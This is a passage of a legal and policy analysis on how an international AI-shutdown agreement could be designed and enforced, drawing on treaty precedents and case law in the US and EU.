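Under the 1986 convention, a government must send its warning "forthwith", state the time, place and nature of the accident, and add information as it becomes available. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 comes closer to requiring a shutdown. A party with an unsafe nuclear plant must make urgent improvements. If it cannot, it "should" carry out plans to close the plant as soon as practically possible. That government judges whether the plant is safe, and may consider energy needs and economic effects when it sets the closing date.

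Lithuania accepted a much firmer duty in 2003. The treaty under which it joined the European Union named the Ignalina nuclear plant, which had two Chernobyl-type reactors, and required Lithuania to close the first before 2005 and the second by the end of 2009. Lithuania met both deadlines. In a 2008 referendum, a large majority voted to keep the plant running longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

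Governments can therefore bind themselves to shut down a valuable technology by a fixed date. But Lithuania received EU membership and money for decommissioning in return. It also had years to prepare, and nobody could copy the reactors to another country.

An AI clause would need to be as precise as Lithuania's and work much faster. It might require each party, within 24 hours of a finding, to order every developer and data-centre operator under its jurisdiction to stop running a named model and to preserve its weights and activity logs for investigators. The drafters would have to state whether the order covered the developer's internal use, modified versions of the model, and successors trained on its output. They would also have to decide whether a hospital or power company that relied on the model could have extra time to replace it.

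The duty would have to be weaker for open-weight models, since nobody can recall every downloaded copy. International lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which a state breaches if it fails to bring about the outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which requires it only to take certain steps. A government could accept only an obligation of conduct for these models, such as making hosting platforms remove the files and banning companies from offering the model as a service.

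None of this would work within 24 hours if a government first had to pass a law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its parties to make it a crime for people and companies on their territory to do what the convention bans states from doing, and many parties were years late in passing those laws. An AI treaty could avoid that delay by requiring each state to give one of its authorities the power to order a shutdown before the state could join.

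### How the stop ends

The WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. An expiry date suits a suspension after an incident because the developer may be able to find and fix the fault. It also requires officials who want more time to explain why.

Scher and colleagues want the opposite default, a halt that lasts until the danger has passed, potentially for decades. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting it, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (failures to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus on which methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The details remain open. A government that wanted to resume training could claim that the consensus existed, and one behind in the race would have a reason to deny it.

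Whether a suspension should lapse by default depends on which mistake would be worse. A dangerous model may come back if its suspension lapses by accident, but if the suspension cannot lapse, a rival government can keep a safe model off the market by refusing to vote on lifting it. A treaty could, for example, limit the first suspension to 90 days and reserve indefinite withdrawal for models whose developers could not show that they had fixed the fault.

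The developer would also need a way to ask for its model back. Because it would not be a party to the treaty, it would depend on its home government to ask at the international level. Otherwise it would have to challenge the shutdown order in a national court, which could usually review the order but not the international finding behind it.

### Updating the technical limits

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The MIRI draft restricts research partly to slow this decline.

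Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and some researchers recommend a review every couple of months. Parliaments cannot ratify a new treaty that often. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls many of its numbers guesses that might not belong in the treaty text. It compares them with the details of nuclear inspections, which each country settles with the International Atomic Energy Agency in a separate agreement.

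The best precedent for quick changes is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Its parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. They try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after official notice of the decision, the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it.

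The original protocol would only have halved the use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the 1990s. The parties agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. In practice the parties have relied on consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react if it lost a vote.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol cannot add a new chemical. When the parties decided in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases that warm the climate, they needed a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States took six years to ratify it. An AI treaty would have the same problem if its parties could adjust the threshold for training compute but later wanted to measure something else, such as the compute a model uses when answering. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more flexible,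 and in 2019 its parties added the Novichok nerve agents to its most restricted list without a new ratification.

States that dislike majority voting could copy the International Health Regulations, whose amendments bind every party that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, within the ten months allowed, so they do not bind it. The same opt-out in an AI treaty would let the leading developer's home state reject each stricter threshold and remain a party.

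Even an adjustment that binds a state immediately may not bind the companies in it. If a national statute specifies 10²⁴ FLOP, the legislature will have to change the number. If the statute instead refers to the treaty's threshold "as adjusted from time to time", the new figure can apply without further legislation, provided the constitution allows the legislature to give up that much control.

### The Security Council route

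A treaty binds only the states that join it, but the UN Security Council can bind all 193 UN members. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures that the Charter requires every member to carry out, even if they conflict with another treaty.

The Council has used this power to control private conduct and dangerous technology. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. In 2006, the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, and it imposed sanctions when Iran did not. Iran continued enrichment for years and accepted limits only through negotiation. The Council could use the same power to find that a particular AI model threatened the peace and require every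 state to keep it off servers in its territory.

A resolution needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. Most frontier developers are based in one of these five states. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI at a Council meeting in September 2026, The Indian Express reported. The Council might still agree to act against a stolen model held by a criminal group, because no permanent member would want to protect the group.

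The permanent members can also agree in advance that a measure will take effect unless the Council votes against it, so that none of them can veto the measure itself. In 2015 the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under Resolution 2231, but any country in the nuclear deal could report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. An AI resolution could work in the same way, with a suspension taking effect unless the Council voted to cancel it. The United States and China would each have to accept beforehand that they could not veto the suspension of their own models.

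Council resolutions also depend on national law. The British government used a short statute from 1946 to make orders freezing the assets of terrorism suspects, which carried out Council resolutions. In 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down the main order because Parliament had not clearly authorised such a severe restriction of people's rights. The United Kingdom's obligation to the UN did not change, but the government needed Parliament to pass an emergency law to keep the assets frozen. A government that shut down a model relying only on a Council resolution would risk the same result.

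### The Basel model

Banking regulators set international standards without a treaty. The central banks of ten leading economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, caused losses abroad. The committee agrees on standards such as how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Under its charter, these standards have no legal force, but each member promises to write them into its own rules. More than 100 countries, including many that had no seat on the committee, adopted the first capital standard, from 1988.

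The design is attractive for AI because the United States and China both belong to the committee, which can update a standard without ratification by any parliament. National rules also bind banks directly. Each country's officials inspect their own banks, so an AI equivalent would not require giving foreigners access to model weights, which Chatham House expects China to refuse. Regulators could agree on a common incident questionnaire and a list of findings that should lead to a suspension. Each regulator would then need the legal power to order a suspension.

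Compliance has been good but uneven. The committee reviews its members' rules and publishes grades. In 2014 it rated the European Union "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, and the main consequence was embarrassment. By January 2023, members were due to apply the last part of the standards written after the 2008 financial crisis, but the United Kingdom has postponed most of it until January 2027. Delays that long would defeat the purpose of an AI threshold that needs changing every year.

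Banks and their governments have a commercial reason to follow the standards, because foreign regulators and investors distrust banks from countries that ignore them. AI developers have no such incentive yet. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest one in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Under their proposal, countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. This might persuade a company that wants customers in those countries, but it would have less influence over models the company uses only internally.

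The Basel standards also leave emergencies to national regulators. They do not oblige one country to recognise another's decision to close a failing bank, which separate arrangements cover. If American and Chinese regulators adopted a common AI standard of this kind and one then declined to suspend a dangerous model, the other could do little more than give the first a poor rating.

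## Legal force in the United States

An agreement to stop dangerous models would achieve little without legal force in the United States, where many leading developers are based. A president can commit the country in four ways, which differ in who must approve the commitment and whether any official gains the power to stop a model.

### The four forms

American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do, only for agreements that two-thirds of the senators voting have approved under Article II of the Constitution. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) explains that the United States makes most of its international commitments in other ways. Both houses of Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement by ordinary legislation, and a president can conclude a sole executive agreement without Congress. These three forms all bind the United States internationally,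 while a fourth, the non-binding arrangement, does not.

| Form | What it changes in domestic law | How long it takes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | Ranks with federal statutes if self-executing; otherwise nothing until Congress legislates | Months at best, often years | Presidents withdraw alone; a later statute can override it in American courts |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Whatever the accompanying statute provides | Months to years | A president's power to leave alone is disputed; only Congress can repeal the statute |
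| Sole executive agreement | Little, outside a few fields such as settling claims | Can bind on signature | A later president can leave; Congress can override it |
| Non-binding arrangement | Nothing | As long as the talks take | A later president can drop it at once |

The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, eight months after Barack Obama signed it in 2010. It has still not consented to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it received in 1994. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, but neither party is close to the two-thirds of the Senate needed to approve a treaty, so an AI treaty would need support from both.

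Approval by both houses is easier, although most bills still need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, the prevailing view is that a president can use this form whenever a treaty could be used. An arms control precedent is Richard Nixon's 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers, which Congress approved by joint resolution about four months after he signed it. This form has another advantage for a shutdown agreement, because the same bill can approve the agreement, name an authority to carry it out and set penalties for disobeying the authority's orders.

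None of these forms constrains later governments very much. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to withdraw from treaties. Donald Trump's first administration announced its exit from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required. Congress can also pass a statute that contradicts an agreement. American judges follow whichever is later, but the United States is still bound by the agreement in its relations with its treaty partners.

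A statute is harder to undo. If Congress created a shutdown power when it approved an AI agreement, a later president could perhaps leave the agreement. The power would remain in law until Congress repealed it or it expired on a date set in the statute, although that president could decline to use it.

### A binding obligation that courts cannot enforce

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police who arrested him had not told him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to. Mexico sued the United States, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice held in *Avena* that 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences even if they had missed a deadline under state law. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying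 that state courts would give effect to the decision. The Texas courts refused because Medellín had raised the point too late.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that refusal in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that *Avena* had created an international obligation for the United States, then considered whether anything made that obligation domestic law.

1. The Optional Protocol, under which the United States had agreed to be sued, only gave the international court jurisdiction. It did not specify what effect a judgment would have.
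2. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Roberts read this as a promise of future action by the president and Congress.
3. The Charter's only remedy for disobedience is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Automatic enforcement by judges would have removed a choice that the president and the Senate knew they were keeping.
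4. The international court's own statute limits the effect of a judgment to the states in the case, and Medellín was an individual.
5. Congress had passed no statute to carry out such judgments.

The Court judged the president's memorandum by a test that Justice Robert Jackson devised in 1952, when the Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when the act conflicts with Congress's will. Roberts put the memorandum in the weakest category because the Senate had consented to these treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect by themselves. Bush could comply with *Avena* by any other lawful means, but he could not make it binding on state courts.

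Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. In January 2009, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached an order to prevent his execution while a further case was pending.

An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Suppose each party "undertakes to suspend" any model that an international council names, and the council names one of OpenAI's. If OpenAI kept the model running, the United States would be in breach, but the clause would not allow an American judge to order the company to stop. A presidential memorandum would not give a judge that power either.

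Drafters could write that the council's findings take effect directly in national courts. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Medellín*, thought it unrealistic to expect such language in a treaty among many countries, since each has its own rules for bringing treaties into domestic law. The Senate often declares that a treaty is not self-executing when it consents to ratification, and such a declaration could defeat the clause. Lawyers also generally agree that a treaty cannot create a federal crime without a statute, so Congress would have to pass one before an executive could be jailed for ignoring a shutdown order.

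### How courts read the statute

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made her friend pregnant. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn to her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute forbade anyone to use a chemical weapon, and defined the term broadly enough to cover almost any toxic chemical used to hurt someone.

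In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices sided with Bond. Six held that the statute did not cover her conduct, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to take over the punishment of local assaults from the states. The other three thought the statute covered her conduct but was unconstitutional as applied to her. The majority did not decide the constitutional question and left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which allows Congress to pass legislation carrying out a valid treaty even if its other powers might not support that legislation.

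Congress would seldom need that extra power to regulate frontier developers, since they sell across state lines and Congress can already regulate interstate commerce. *Bond* matters more for open-weight models. If a statute forbade anyone to "operate a listed model", a judge might hesitate to apply it to a student who ran a downloaded copy at home. Congress could prevent that hesitation by stating that the ban covers private use and copies people already have.

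### What a president can do alone

In January 1981, Iran agreed to release the American hostages it had held for more than a year. In return, President Carter promised, among other things, to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. He did this without asking Congress. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, was suing Iran's atomic energy organisation for about $3.4 million and had obtained a court order holding Iranian assets to cover the debt. The US government cancelled that order, sent the assets out of the country and suspended the lawsuit.

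The Supreme Court upheld all three steps in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). It held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 authorised the president to cancel the order and transfer the assets. No statute authorised him to suspend the lawsuit, but the Court allowed it because presidents had settled citizens' claims against foreign governments for generations, and Congress had known about the practice and accepted it.

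*Medellín* later limited this reasoning to a narrow set of cases about settling claims. Presidents have no comparable history of promising foreign governments that American companies will stop running their software. A president could sign a sole executive agreement with China requiring each country to suspend a model after a serious incident. The agreement could bind the United States, but the president would still need a statute to make an American developer obey.

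### Telling Congress

A president who chooses one of the quicker forms must usually report it to Congress. Congress created this duty in the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 because it feared that presidents were using executive agreements to avoid the Senate, and in 2022 it extended the duty to "qualifying" non-binding instruments. Under the current rules, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the Secretary of State must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly report with the texts finalised in the previous month and the legal authority for each. The State Department must also publish most of these texts within 120 days after they take effect.

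A non-binding instrument with a foreign government qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements for detaining deportees in El Salvador, and the administration submitted the diplomatic notes the next month.

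The US–China incident channel easily meets the test of significance in the State Department's regulation, where the relevant factors include an instrument's importance to relations with the other country and the interest of Congress and the public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) as a way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents.

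The Act exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or any part of the intelligence community. This exemption probably does not apply now, because the Treasury leads the American side (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). It might apply later if the government gave the channel to an intelligence agency. The Treasury itself has an intelligence office that belongs to the intelligence community.

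A harder problem is that there may be no text to send. The two governments published separate accounts of their understanding in September. The Act requires officials to write down the substance of a binding oral agreement, but the Congressional Research Service finds no equally explicit rule for non-binding ones. The State Department could therefore argue that the September understanding gave it nothing to report. That argument would be much harder to make about a written protocol listing the incidents each side must report to the other, unless the exemption for defence and intelligence applied.

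The understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, is even more likely to fall outside these requirements. If it is oral and non-binding, the writing requirement probably does not cover it. Even if it were written down, the Pentagon would presumably carry it out under its own authorities.

Failing to report an agreement has limited consequences. Under the State Department's regulation, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023), a breach of its rules does not invalidate an agreement. But the publisher of Lawfare, a national security law website, has sued the department for publishing texts late or not at all, and on 31 August 2026 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. A member of the public who wanted to read an AI incident protocol could bring a similar claim.

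### How a developer could fight a shutdown order

If an international panel found a model dangerous and the US government ordered its American developer to suspend it, the developer would probably ask a federal court to block the order within days. Its lawyers could make four arguments, the best of which would usually be that no statute authorised the order.

A president would be tempted to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can use it to regulate or prohibit many dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on almost every trading partner. In February, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts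 wrote that the words "regulate" and "importation" could not "bear such weight", according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026).

The government would answer that the ruling concerned taxes. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a memorandum by the law firm Paul, Weiss, identifies the distinction between regulating imports and taxing them as the core of the decision. Because a shutdown order imposes no tax, and IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the use of property the statute covers, the tariff ruling does not by itself defeat a shutdown order.

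The developer would have a stronger case under IEEPA's other limits. A model that an American company trains and runs in Texas for American customers may involve no foreign property interest, and the danger may not come from abroad. The July breach of Hugging Face, for example, began inside an American company. IEEPA also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception to block Trump's first orders against TikTok, and a developer could argue that model weights or a chatbot's answers also qualify.

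The developer could also argue that courts should not read such a large power into general words. Roberts used this argument, known as the major questions doctrine, in *Learning Resources*, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The government would reply that the doctrine lacks majority support in cases about foreign affairs. The government could also use a different statute, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. If Congress wrote a statute for the agreement, an order under that statute would largely avoid the dispute.

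An AI developer has a stronger due process claim to a hearing than to keeping its model online. The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives it of property. In 2012, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company rebut it. An AI developer could demand the same, including access to the unclassified parts of the international panel's finding.

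The government would argue it had to act first because waiting was dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1981, when it upheld a law that lets federal inspectors immediately halt a coal mine that endangers the public, provided the owner can get a prompt hearing afterwards. This argument would probably justify a short emergency suspension, but it would be a weaker defence for an indefinite withdrawal, especially if officials refused to show the developer what the panel had relied on.

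Free speech is the least settled of the four. In 2000 a federal appeals court agreed with Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish encryption software online, that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights are long lists of numbers that nobody can usefully read, so courts may treat them differently. Developers of open-weight models would have the strongest claim, since an order against them would stop them from publishing. A company offering a hosted model could argue that the order stopped its users from receiving information.

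In reply, the government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted it because stopping China from collecting Americans' data was a sufficient reason unrelated to any message. Officials could make the same defense of an order issued because a model could break into hospital networks, but an order issued because they disliked the model's political answers would probably fail.

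Finally, the developer could claim that the order took its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. A successful claim would ordinarily bring money long after the order, and would not restart the model. The precedents mostly favour the government. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close to free miners for more useful work. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken over the mines. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

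A demand to hand over the weights would put the government at greater risk of owing compensation. In 2015, the Supreme Court required compensation when officials told farmers to surrender part of their raisin crop. A government that only wanted to stop a model would therefore do better to leave the weights with the developer, under seal if necessary.

### Whether an agreement would override state AI laws

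California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Suppose the United States and China agreed to bar anyone from disclosing a shared incident to other authorities for 30 days. A developer in California could not obey both rules, and which rule prevailed would depend on the form of the agreement.

A self-executing treaty would prevail over California's deadline, because the Constitution makes treaties supreme over state law. In 1796 the Supreme Court used the peace treaty with Britain to override a Virginia law that had let residents escape debts to British creditors. If the treaty were not self-executing, the deadline would stay in force until Congress legislated, as Texas's procedural rules did in *Medellín*.

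With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress could use the accompanying statute to override every state law on frontier models or only those that conflict with the agreement. It can also decide who may challenge a state law in court. Under the statute for the 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, only the federal government can sue to have a state law struck down for conflicting with the agreement.

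Sole executive agreements are less predictable. California required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Clinton agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a German fund. The agreement did not mention state law, but in 2003 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that California's law interfered with the president's policy. The federal government would cite that case in a dispute over AI incident reports. California could answer that the Court later explained the ruling, in *Medellín*, as resting on the long practice of settling claims by executive agreement, and would probably win.

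If the 30-day rule appeared only in a non-binding arrangement, the developer would still have to meet California's reporting deadline. Most conflicts would be less direct. For example, a developer can comply with both an international agreement and a state law that demands stricter testing, so the state law would usually survive unless Congress clearly chose to replace it.

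## Legal force in the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Japan

An AI treaty approved by the US Senate would still need legal force in every other country that joined it. Such a treaty might require each party to order its developers to suspend a named model within 24 hours of an international finding. In the EU, that duty could override national statutes. In the UK, it would not change anyone's legal duties until Parliament passed an act. Chinese courts apply treaties directly in some commercial cases, but these would not include a shutdown order. Japanese courts rank treaties above statutes, but apply only treaties with precise terms.

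### When the European Union can act alone

The EU can conclude treaties in its own name. Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this in several cases, including when an agreement is likely to affect common EU rules. In that case, Article 3 makes the EU's power exclusive, so member states may not conclude the agreement themselves. Otherwise, they could undermine their common rules by promising something different to outsiders. The European Court of Justice first set out this principle in 1971, in a dispute over an agreement on lorry crews' working hours.

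The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets common rules for AI systems and models on the EU market, and allows regulators to withdraw those systems and models. When the EU joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, national ministers found in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the convention and the AI Act largely overlap, that the EU's power was therefore exclusive, and that only the EU should become a party.

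The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Its 27 states are members but do not plan to ratify separately, so the three must come from the other 19 members, such as the United Kingdom, Norway or Ukraine. The EU also wants 27 votes in the body that oversees the convention. If it cannot get them, the ministers want the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose that the EU's member states join the convention as well.

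The ministers did not decide who would conclude any future AI agreement. The EU could probably agree, without its member states, to withdraw dangerous models from its market, because the AI Act covers that subject. It is less certain that the EU could promise on its own to pause training, since the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

National security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for that purpose. France, rather than the EU, would therefore have to agree to share intelligence about a stolen model or to suspend one that its army uses. But the Court of Justice interprets member states' responsibility for national security narrowly. In 2020 it rejected several governments' argument that EU law did not cover national laws requiring telecom companies to keep customers' data for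 security reasons. A French order to a private AI company would not fall outside EU law just because the government cited security.

If an agreement covers both EU and national powers, the EU and its member states often conclude it together. These "mixed agreements" can take years to conclude. Wallonia, a region of Belgium, delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in October 2016. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, but eight years after the signing, France and Italy were among the states that had not ratified it. The EU avoided this problem with Singapore by putting trade and investment protection in separate agreements, and the trade agreement entered into force in 2019. AI negotiators could likewise put market withdrawal in one agreement and intelligence-sharing in another.

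### How the EU approves and applies an agreement

Under Article 218, the Commission normally negotiates, while the Council of national ministers authorises the talks, the signature and the conclusion of the agreement, usually by a qualified majority. Lewik's *Consent of the European Parliament when negotiating international agreements, Article 218 TFEU* lists the cases in which the European Parliament must consent. They include agreements in fields where Parliament shares the power to legislate, and agreements that set up institutions for cooperation. An AI shutdown agreement would probably need consent on both grounds. Parliament approved the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

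In an urgent case, Parliament and the Council can agree on a deadline for the vote. The Council can also apply an agreement provisionally before Parliament votes, but Parliament may then reject it. In February 2010, Parliament rejected an agreement that gave American investigators access to bank-transfer data, ten days after it began to apply.

A member state or an EU institution can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court says no, the EU cannot go ahead unless it changes the agreement or its member states revise the treaties. In 2017 the Court blocked an agreement with Canada on sharing airline passengers' data because the agreement did not protect privacy well enough. The two sides signed a replacement in 2024. An agreement to share AI incident logs could face the same objection if the logs contained users' conversations.

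An agreement concluded by the EU binds the EU's institutions and its member states. It ranks below the founding treaties but above ordinary EU legislation. Since EU law prevails over national law, the agreement also overrides conflicting national statutes.

A claimant can rely on a provision of an international agreement in court only if the provision has direct effect. The Court of Justice asks whether the provision contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any further measure, and whether the purpose and nature of the agreement allow judges to apply it. In 2005 the Court held that a provision of the EU's partnership agreement with Russia met this test. The provision prohibited discrimination in working conditions against Russians legally employed in the EU. Igor Simutenkov, a Russian footballer who played for Tenerife, could therefore use it against a Spanish football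 federation rule that limited how many players from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) a club could field in national competitions.

The Court has usually refused to let claimants rely on the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). When Portugal tried in 1999, the Court noted that some of the EU's main trading partners did not let their own judges apply those rules. If European judges alone applied them, European politicians would have less room to negotiate than their counterparts. If American courts treated an AI treaty as non-self-executing, as in *Medellín*, European judges would have the same grounds for refusing to let claimants rely on it.

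A 24-hour suspension clause would probably fail the test if it left each party to choose the authority that gives the order, even though the required result would be clear. The EU could also exclude direct effect in the text, as it did in its trade agreement with Canada. The ministers specified that the EU would implement the AI convention only through the AI Act and other EU law. Anyone who wanted a model stopped would therefore do better to rely on the act than on the convention.

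When member states ratify too, their constitutions govern the national part of the agreement. French and Dutch courts can apply treaties without an implementing statute. In France, parliament must authorise ratification of a treaty that changes matters governed by statute. Article 55 of the constitution then ranks the treaty above statutes, provided the other party also applies it. Mistral AI could therefore argue that an agreement with the United States did not override French statutes because the United States was not applying it. If a treaty conflicts with the French constitution, France must amend the constitution before ratifying the treaty. The Dutch constitution has no reciprocity condition, and it is usually read as requiring judges to apply a directly applicable treaty provision even when it conflicts with the constitution itself. A treaty that departs from the Dutch constitution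 therefore needs a two-thirds majority in parliament.

Non-binding texts have some legal consequences in the EU. In 2013 the Commission signed a non-binding text with Switzerland about Swiss payments to EU countries, and in 2016 the Court annulled the decision to sign because the Council had not approved it. The Commission also signed the Call for Control, and may have needed the Council's approval to do so.

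EU legislation can also give legal effect to a text that has none of its own. In 2014 the Court held that the International Organisation of Vine and Wine's non-binding recommendations on winemaking had legal effects in the EU because EU wine legislation referred to them. If EU AI legislation referred in a similar way to an international standard on when to suspend a model, the standard could bind European developers without a treaty.

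### Kadi: when EU judges refuse

In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. UN members had to freeze his money, and the EU did so by regulation within days. In November it also froze the funds of the Al Barakaat International Foundation, a Swedish organisation that Statewatch's *EU implementation of UN Security Council's 'terrorist list' breaches fundamental rights* (2008) describes as part of a network for informal money transfers. Neither Kadi nor the foundation had seen the evidence against them, and no court had examined it.

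Both sued, and in 2005 the EU's lower court rejected their claims. According to Statewatch (2012), the court held that member states had to obey the Security Council under the UN Charter, so EU judges could not review a regulation that carried out the Council's resolutions. The only exception was for *jus cogens*, the few rules, such as the ban on torture, from which no state may depart.

The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It reasoned that it was reviewing an EU regulation, not the Security Council's resolution. The founding treaties protected some older international obligations, including those under the UN Charter, but the Court held that this protection could not permit a challenge to "principles that form part of the very foundations of the Community legal order", which included fundamental rights (quoted in *Kadi v Council and Commission (Common Foreign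 and Security Policy)*).

The Court found three breaches. The EU had given Kadi no reasons for the freeze, so he could not defend himself. Without reasons or evidence, judges could not review the freeze properly. Because he had no chance to put his case, the freeze was also an unjustified restriction of his right to property. The Court accepted that the EU could not have warned him in advance, since he might have moved the money, but held that it should have given him reasons afterwards.

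The Court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat, but kept it in force for up to three months to let the EU correct the procedure, as reported in Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008). The Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi and put him back on the list. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN removed him from its own list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him. In 2013 the Court of Justice rejected the EU institutions' final appeal, holding that they had to substantiate at least one of the reasons against him and had not.

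If the Security Council ordered all states to keep one of Mistral AI's models off servers in their territory, and the EU adopted a regulation to implement the order, Mistral could ask the EU courts to annul the regulation. The EU would have to give the company reasons and produce evidence for at least one of them. Producing that evidence would be difficult if the reasons relied on another government's intelligence or a confidential test. EU judges can examine some secret evidence without showing it to the company, but only if they receive it.

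If Mistral won, member states would still have a duty under the UN Charter to stop the model, but the EU would have lost its means of doing so. EU courts would probably defer no more to the finding of a smaller treaty body, which would have less legal authority than the Security Council. An AI treaty should therefore require a summary of reasons and evidence that governments can show to the developer. A short suspension could start before the developer responded, but a long one without such a summary would probably fail in EU courts.

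### The United Kingdom

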